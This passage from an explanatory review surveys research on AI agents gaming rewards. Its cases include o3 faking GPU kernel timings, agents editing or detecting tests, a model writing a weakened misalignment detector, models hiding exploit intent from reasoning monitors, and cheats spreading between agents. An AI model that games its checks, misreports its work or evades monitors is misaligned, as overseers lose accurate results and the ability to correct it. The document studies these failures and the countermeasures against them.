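A designer can often hide the scoring code and still show the agent what it needs. An autoscaler needs to know how many requests are arriving and how busy its servers are, but it doesn't need to read the program that calculates its reward. If the agent needs to see CPU use and the score also depends on it, the designer can compute the score from a second counter that the agent can't see or change.

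### METR's 2025 study of o3

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described cheating by OpenAI's o3 and other models on software development and AI research tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. Many HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, and no HCAST score can exceed 1. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, a better solution can keep raising the score, and the model could read the entire scoring function.

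In one task, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program searched the running harness for the correct answer, which the harness had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the harness wait for the GPU, so the measured time was close to zero. According to a comment in the program, it would run a real kernel whenever it found no stored answer, so it was written to behave differently under test and in ordinary use. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions another of METR's cases, in which the model replaced the time function itself to trick the scoring code.

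To find cheating on RE-Bench, METR's researchers read the runs with unusually high scores, then every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, where a high score isn't suspicious, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged suspect runs and people reviewed them. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs by another model, it found five cases in total but only two with both methods, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

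METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests that seeing the scoring function may have made it easier to bypass and prompted the model to consider bypassing it.

The comparison can't establish this, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Evidence on how difficulty affects cheating is mixed. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found that agents cheated more on harder tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, but models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. An agent can also gain more from a false running time when its score has no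 upper limit than when the score is capped at 1.

The difference in detection methods probably matters less. Even if METR had missed nine out of ten cases on HCAST, the true rate there would be about 7%, still less than a quarter of the rate on RE-Bench. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of such rates state whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, and warns against pooling rates from different set-ups.

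METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploit was what the user wanted. These answers show that o3 could often recognise cheating when asked, but they don't establish what it was representing when it made the plan.

Telling o3 beforehand not to cheat had little effect. On a task about speeding up a training script, METR tried adding an instruction to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. With each instruction, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences.

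The model's understanding may not matter when judging whether a test is valid. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. METR's count includes runs in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist.

### Changing the warning and leaving the files visible

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated METR's training-script task. The model had to make the script run faster while producing almost the same trained weights. It could get the right weights without training by copying the reference model's, and the task text told it where to find the scoring code.

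o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs. Adding a sentence that it had to train its own model and couldn't copy the reference didn't help. With the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", it cheated in 3 of 10 runs, and in the others it tried plausible ways of speeding up the training.

If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. But with only ten runs, the true rate after the warning could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The experiment covered one task, in a version that may differ slightly from METR's, and used only GPT-5 as the judge. A warning about disqualification could also encourage a model to hide its cheating better, and the judge might then miss it.

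The scoring code was equally visible with and without the warning, so visibility alone did not determine how often o3 cheated. Roth and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They put the reference solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder the agent could open, and recorded every access with file monitors. The share of runs in which an agent accessed these files depended on the model and the instruction.

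| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid a possible vulnerability | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Some of the accesses in the first row may not have been cheating. Roth and colleagues meant a notice in the folder to discourage exploration, but its text only explains what the files are for. On one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

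An agent that is forbidden to read its scoring code can still learn a lot about it if it can run the code as often as it likes. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already executed the solution and test scripts, and reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

### Hiding the tests

*ImpossibleBench* comes closest to a controlled test of visibility. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct output for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, but a solution could pass only by violating them. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these impossible tasks.

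Zhong and colleagues then compared tests that agents could read and edit, tests they could only read, and hidden tests. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero but also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests restored those scores and prevented editing, but agents could still write code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

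Hiding the tests brings the rate of this exploit close to zero because an agent that can't see the altered test has no reason to return 3 and would rarely guess it. The result doesn't show whether the agent would stop looking for other exploits, such as replacing a timer, which it could do without seeing any test.

Agents may also try to discover scoring rules that their designers have hidden. In August 2026, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research reported on agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI that July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents' most common reason for taking part was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

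### Feedback within one session

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how seeing its score changes a model's behavior. They gave then-current OpenAI models tasks that offered a high reward only for gaming. In one, a model had to report on a checklist of research work and could score well only by editing the checklist to show work it had not done. After each failure, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again with its earlier attempts still in its context.

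GPT-4o-mini never found this exploit in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of the sessions with feedback. Extra tries alone can't explain the difference, because no successes in 10,000 attempts suggests a true rate below about 0.03%, and at that rate ten independent tries would succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. More capable models found the exploit more often, in up to 97% of sessions, though the two strongest had only 32 sessions each.

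The sessions combined a visible reward, a request to reflect and a record of past attempts, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The tasks also offered no honest way to get a high reward, so a model told to improve had little to try besides exploits. Feedback alone didn't lead GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to edit the code that calculated their reward, which was the most serious exploit available.

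*ImpossibleBench* found a smaller effect when the models could also succeed honestly on other tasks. Allowing several submissions, and reporting the failed tests after each, raised the average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the solvable versions from 80% to 83%.

An agent with memory can keep using an exploit once it has found it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer stored in a hidden file. Three of the five models they considered for this test used the file at some point. These three often needed several games to find it, and then almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that a model that remembers where the answer is doesn't need to search for it again.

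### Public and private scores in SpecBench

*SpecBench*, published in May 2026, studies agents that improve code against a score they can see while researchers keep a second score private. In the main study, agents build whole programs, such as a database or a compiler. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the private tests check whether the features work together.

On the compiler task, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a lookup table. It could build that table only because it could read the test programs. Its 2,900-line "compiler" just looked up the stored results, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the private ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the private ones, but the search kept the lookup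 table because it scored higher.

Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When the researchers added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and private pass rates on a database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points. On the compiler task, more visible tests widened the gap by 25 points.

An earlier version of *SpecBench*, included as an appendix, measures the gap between public and private scores on code optimisation. For 43 GPU kernels, the public score was the kernel's speedup in isolation, and the private score was the training speed of a full model that used it. For ten algorithm problems, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. A run counts as hacking if the public score improved but the private one did not. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private one, each relative to the starting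 performance.

| Tasks | Model | Hacking rate | Hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 |
| GPU kernels | GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 |
| GPU kernels | Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 |
| Algorithms | Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| Algorithms | GPT-5.1-Codex | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Algorithms | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate but the largest gap, so a lower hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean a less misleading public score. The gaps on the algorithm tasks are very uncertain. Gemini's, for example, is 2.24 with a reported spread of ±2.10.

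These rates would be far too high as estimates of deliberate cheating. Speeding up one kernel may barely affect a full model's training time, so timing noise could make a real improvement look like a slowdown, which *SpecBench* would count as hacking. The gap between public and private scores is still informative. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the gap was substantially larger in runs that a judging model had labelled as reward hacking.

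The difference also grew as the agents searched longer. On the kernel tasks, the share with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100.

The researchers then tested whether a model could detect its own exploits. At certain points, they showed it the history of its search, including code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, they added that warning to later prompts. The table gives hacking rates averaged over the three models.

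| When the model reviewed its search | GPU kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It's hard to see why a review would help at 15% of steps but not at 10% or 20%, so that improvement may be partly noise. Reviewing each new best score lowered the kernel rate by 19 points and raised the algorithm rate by 21. One possible reason is that the review gave the model more information about its search, but the model still had to improve the public score.

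Every agent in these comparisons could see its public score. *SpecBench* therefore shows how large the gap between a visible score and a private one can be, but not how much of that gap comes from the agent seeing its public score.

### An experiment that would isolate visibility

To measure the effect of seeing a reading, researchers would need to vary only whether the agent sees it. They could use the background service, require it to answer every request correctly, and reward the agent with 1 − u. A randomly chosen half of the runs would show the agent u every five seconds. The other half would show an unrelated number in the same format, so that both groups had the same amount to read. Both groups would have the same task, reward, file permissions and number of attempts, and neither could read the scoring code.

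Both groups could use the same known exploit, such as fitting work between timer interrupts. A second measurement, out of the agent's reach, would record true processor use. The researchers would track how many agents used the exploit, how soon they found it, and whether they stopped using it once scoring ended. They would also compare the two groups' genuine savings, because an agent that sees u may learn to do its real work more efficiently.

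Two more groups could see the same two displays but be rewarded only for correct answers, to test where the incentive comes from. If agents that see u exploit it only when it affects their reward, the incentive comes from the reward. If they also try to lower it when doing so earns them nothing, as a language model with a general habit of raising scores might, the display itself gives them a target. A separate version could hide u from all agents and vary their access to the scoring code.

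Such an experiment would need many more runs than the replication of METR's task. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 10% to 20% requires about 200 runs per group. Each run could be a fresh session if the agent is a fixed language model, but an agent that learns during the experiment would have to be trained separately for each run, because repeated tests of one trained policy only show what that policy happened to learn.

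## What training on gameable rewards teaches, and what reduces it

A language model's habit of chasing scores, learned in earlier training, may start with small exploits, such as writing code to pass one particular test. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model that learns such exploits will go on to tamper with its reward.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

In an early test of this, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming, starting with flattering a user's political views and moving on to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model the chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been rewarded for doing. It did so, but in fewer than 1% of trials.

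That rate is low for a finished model but less reassuring for one still in training, which can make a rare exploit common.

Later experiments used supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless exploits also used exploits that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The models' awareness of being tested may have affected the result.

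A model can also learn how to exploit a task without being inclined to do it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers finetuned two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of the exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

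### Training in exploitable coding environments

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, started with a model that had only learned to predict text. They gave it knowledge of exploits through prompts or specially written documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a selection of coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where it learned to use the exploits.

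The model also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. This is the result closest to reward tampering, because developers could use such a tool to calculate a later reward. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

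However, the researchers told the model about exploits and chose environments where they would work, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has these effects. The same objection applies to Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues. According to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), training on deliberately vulnerable environments in that study produced agents that attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards.

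Developers also build exploitable environments by accident, as with KernelBench's timer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied more ordinary training by comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to use the exploit. The tasks also mostly measured gaming, so they don't show how often ordinary training leads to tampering.

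### Whether a model sides with the grader

A model might learn many separate exploits without caring about reward, as Turner's argument suggests. It might instead learn to work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards, and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

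To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They finetuned two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who valued honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measured how much the belief about the grader mattered. The researchers did not put the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

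They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different stages of reinforcement learning) that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
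| Late | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it learned from the documents, so the large difference comes mainly from the other copy, which started keeping its promises once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that copy might have concluded that the model was honest.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. The tendency to follow the grader's preference, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, the tendency to follow either one changed much less. So the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

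Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to exploit tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Turner's essay left open whether language models would learn about reward in this way, and these results suggest that some do. The results don't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The tasks gave the model no way to alter its reward, so they did not test whether it would tamper with it.

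### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning because following the grader works in many environments. Van der Weij and colleagues make a related prediction in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework published in December 2026. For a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

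Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts in one environment. An exploit that works only there and a general habit of studying the grader could each earn reward in all 10,000. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, the exploit can earn reward in only 100 attempts, but the habit can still earn it in all 10,000. But doing each task honestly is also a general strategy, so variety favours reward-seeking over honest work only if reward-seeking earns more or is easier to learn.

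*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits spread during training. For a trait that training can change only by making some responses more likely than others, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, s)

Here s measures the trait in each response, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. Suppose 20% of responses try to guess the grader's preferences. If an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average and the probability of the others by 0.95, their share rises to 24%. A trait can become more common this way even if it isn't part of the reward's definition, as long as responses with the trait tend to score higher.

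The paper illustrates this with a small artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common during training, and those that correlated negatively became less common.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Exploits can also spread without training, when agents see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on released models. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

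When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

After each round, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show which submissions had been accepted. A single accepted cheat in this record strongly affected most models.

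| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may provide a method that works, since no honest solution could pass. To test the effect of permission, Vaid changed only what the record said about the code. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but many agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

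The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The models' weights never changed, so most of the effect seems to have depended on the text of the conversation.

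Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no submission carried an acceptance label. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Warnings were less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In the team experiments, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

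In most of these experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task had a fault that honest work could not overcome. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which an exploit arose without being planted. One of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a weakness in the proof checker. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, so other agents could read the exploit and copy it. Some agents also checked suspicious proofs, warned the others and proposed repairs. NVIDIA's kernel-writing agents also built on one another's work, so a program with a false timing could spread similarly.

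### Penalties, discarded attempts, permission and repair

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, compares four ways of preventing a model from learning to tamper during training. The model solved programming problems and earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. A loophole let it replace the function that ran the tests with its own. It tried this in 0.09% of answers before training, but learned to do it within about 100 training steps.

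The researchers then added monitors that flagged suspected exploits. They either subtracted 3 points from each flagged answer or excluded it from training. In a third approach, inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that exploits were acceptable and removed that instruction afterwards. They also trained without the loophole to show what repairing the environment would achieve. They ran each set-up three times.

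| Countermeasure | Tampering after training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% of answers | Some runs lost correct answers |
| Loophole repaired | About 0% | Someone must find the loophole |
| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% | None measured |
| Discarding, perfect monitor | 0.9% | None measured |
| Penalty, 90% accurate monitor | 15% on average; one run learned to tamper | Honest answers sometimes penalised |
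| Penalty, language-model judge | Reduced | Much less improvement in coding |
| Discarding, language-model judge | Two of three runs learned to tamper | Much less improvement in coding |
| Inoculation prompting | Varied widely between runs | Largest for the most protective prompt |

With a perfect monitor, both methods produced models that were slightly better at programming than models trained without the loophole. But a perfect monitor requires trustworthy tests, and a developer who had such tests could use them to calculate the reward.

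Penalties worked better than discarding because they lowered the model's reward for tampering. Discarding removed the successful exploits but kept correct answers that also replaced the test function. These answers earned full reward, so attempts to replace the function became more common, as the Price equation would predict for a trait that accompanies high reward. When the monitor made mistakes, discarding harmed coding performance slightly less than penalties did.

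A penalty can also be too small for the monitor's error rate. With the 90% accurate monitor, a flagged exploit kept only the 0.5 points for format, while a missed one earned 3.5. Exploits therefore averaged

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

An honest but incorrect answer earned only 0.5, so tampering was still more rewarding. A penalty above 3.33 points would have reversed this, but it would also have punished honest answers more severely when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

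How well a monitor works depends on more than its accuracy. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was about 80% accurate during training. Combined with a penalty, it reduced tampering to 0%, a better result than the 90% accurate monitor's. The probe may have detected signs that came before the exploit, though three runs are too few to be sure.

Inoculation prompting worked better in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where it had a different aim. It was meant to keep the model from extending its cheating into deception and sabotage, even if it still used the exploits. According to The Decoder, telling the model during training that exploits were allowed greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, and strictly forbidding them increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to break rules if it is rewarded for breaking one, but not if it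 is rewarded for something it was allowed to do. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

This does not mean developers should permit exploits after training. Vaid's sentence about accepted code made cheating more common, and Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" to a prompt can substantially reduce it. These prompts affect only the current task, whereas an instruction given during training also affects what the model learns from its rewards.

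Fixing the environment removes the reward for the exploit without relying on a monitor, but is hard to do completely. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts in 2026 to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, and warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. A careless fix can also make an environment reject honest work, as the hardened KernelBench harness did. Decoupled approval, described earlier, is an alternative when developers cannot fully secure the channel that carries the reward.

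### When the model learns to exploit the monitor

A monitor used in training becomes part of the reward, so a model can learn to game the monitor too. In the Qwen3-4B runs that ended in tampering, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In some of these runs, the model's answers had changed in ways that made exploits harder for the monitor to recognise. There were too few such runs to establish that evasion caused the fall.

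Stronger evidence comes from experiments by Baker and colleagues in 2025, which Vaid summarises. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect exploits in coding tasks. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and trained the model heavily, the model kept using exploits but stopped revealing its intention in the reasoning. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of another training run after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

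A monitor's performance on a fixed set of answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests added little. The judge in the Qwen3-4B experiment, a cheaper model that gave a single quick verdict, was right about 67% of the time on answers collected beforehand and about 50% during training.

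One precaution is to keep a second monitor that has no influence on the reward. The model then gets no direct benefit from deceiving it, and a growing gap between the two monitors' results would suggest that the first is becoming less reliable.

### Current cheating rates

Two benchmarks from late 2026 give very different impressions of how often released models cheat. Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents in ten categories of work and found overall rates from 11.2% to 77.9%. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, and its lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's figures for some of the weaker models.

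| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not tested | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Much of the contrast comes from comparing one model's result with a range for nine others. CheatBench did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, and some of Gray Swan's rates also exceed 60%. For the three models in both columns, CheatBench's rates are 1.2 to 2.7 times Gray Swan's. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is far below the other two models' on both benchmarks.

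The design of CheatBench probably explains some of the remaining difference. Each task is hard to do honestly and contains a planted clue to a way of cheating. In one, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue does not. The prompts usually rely on common sense to rule out cheating, because an explicit ban would hint that someone was checking. Phan and colleagues argue that tests with explicit bans may underestimate cheating in everyday use.

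Cheating rates also varied widely by kind of work. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every menial-computation task and in none of the software-engineering ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate but cheated in 62% of mathematical research tasks. The software around the model also affects the rate. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's agent software with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

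A low rate can still mean frequent cheating. With a 0.8% chance of cheating per opportunity, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. For this reason, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

Neither CheatBench nor *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives a separate rate for rewards based on processor time, memory or running time. Most CheatBench tasks test whether an agent looks up an answer it should have worked out, which involves no false measurement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes somewhat closer, because its tasks include improving a program's performance and offer chances to tamper with functions used in the evaluation. Its exploit rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%, but they combine these exploits with others, such as skipping checks and inferring answers from nearby files.
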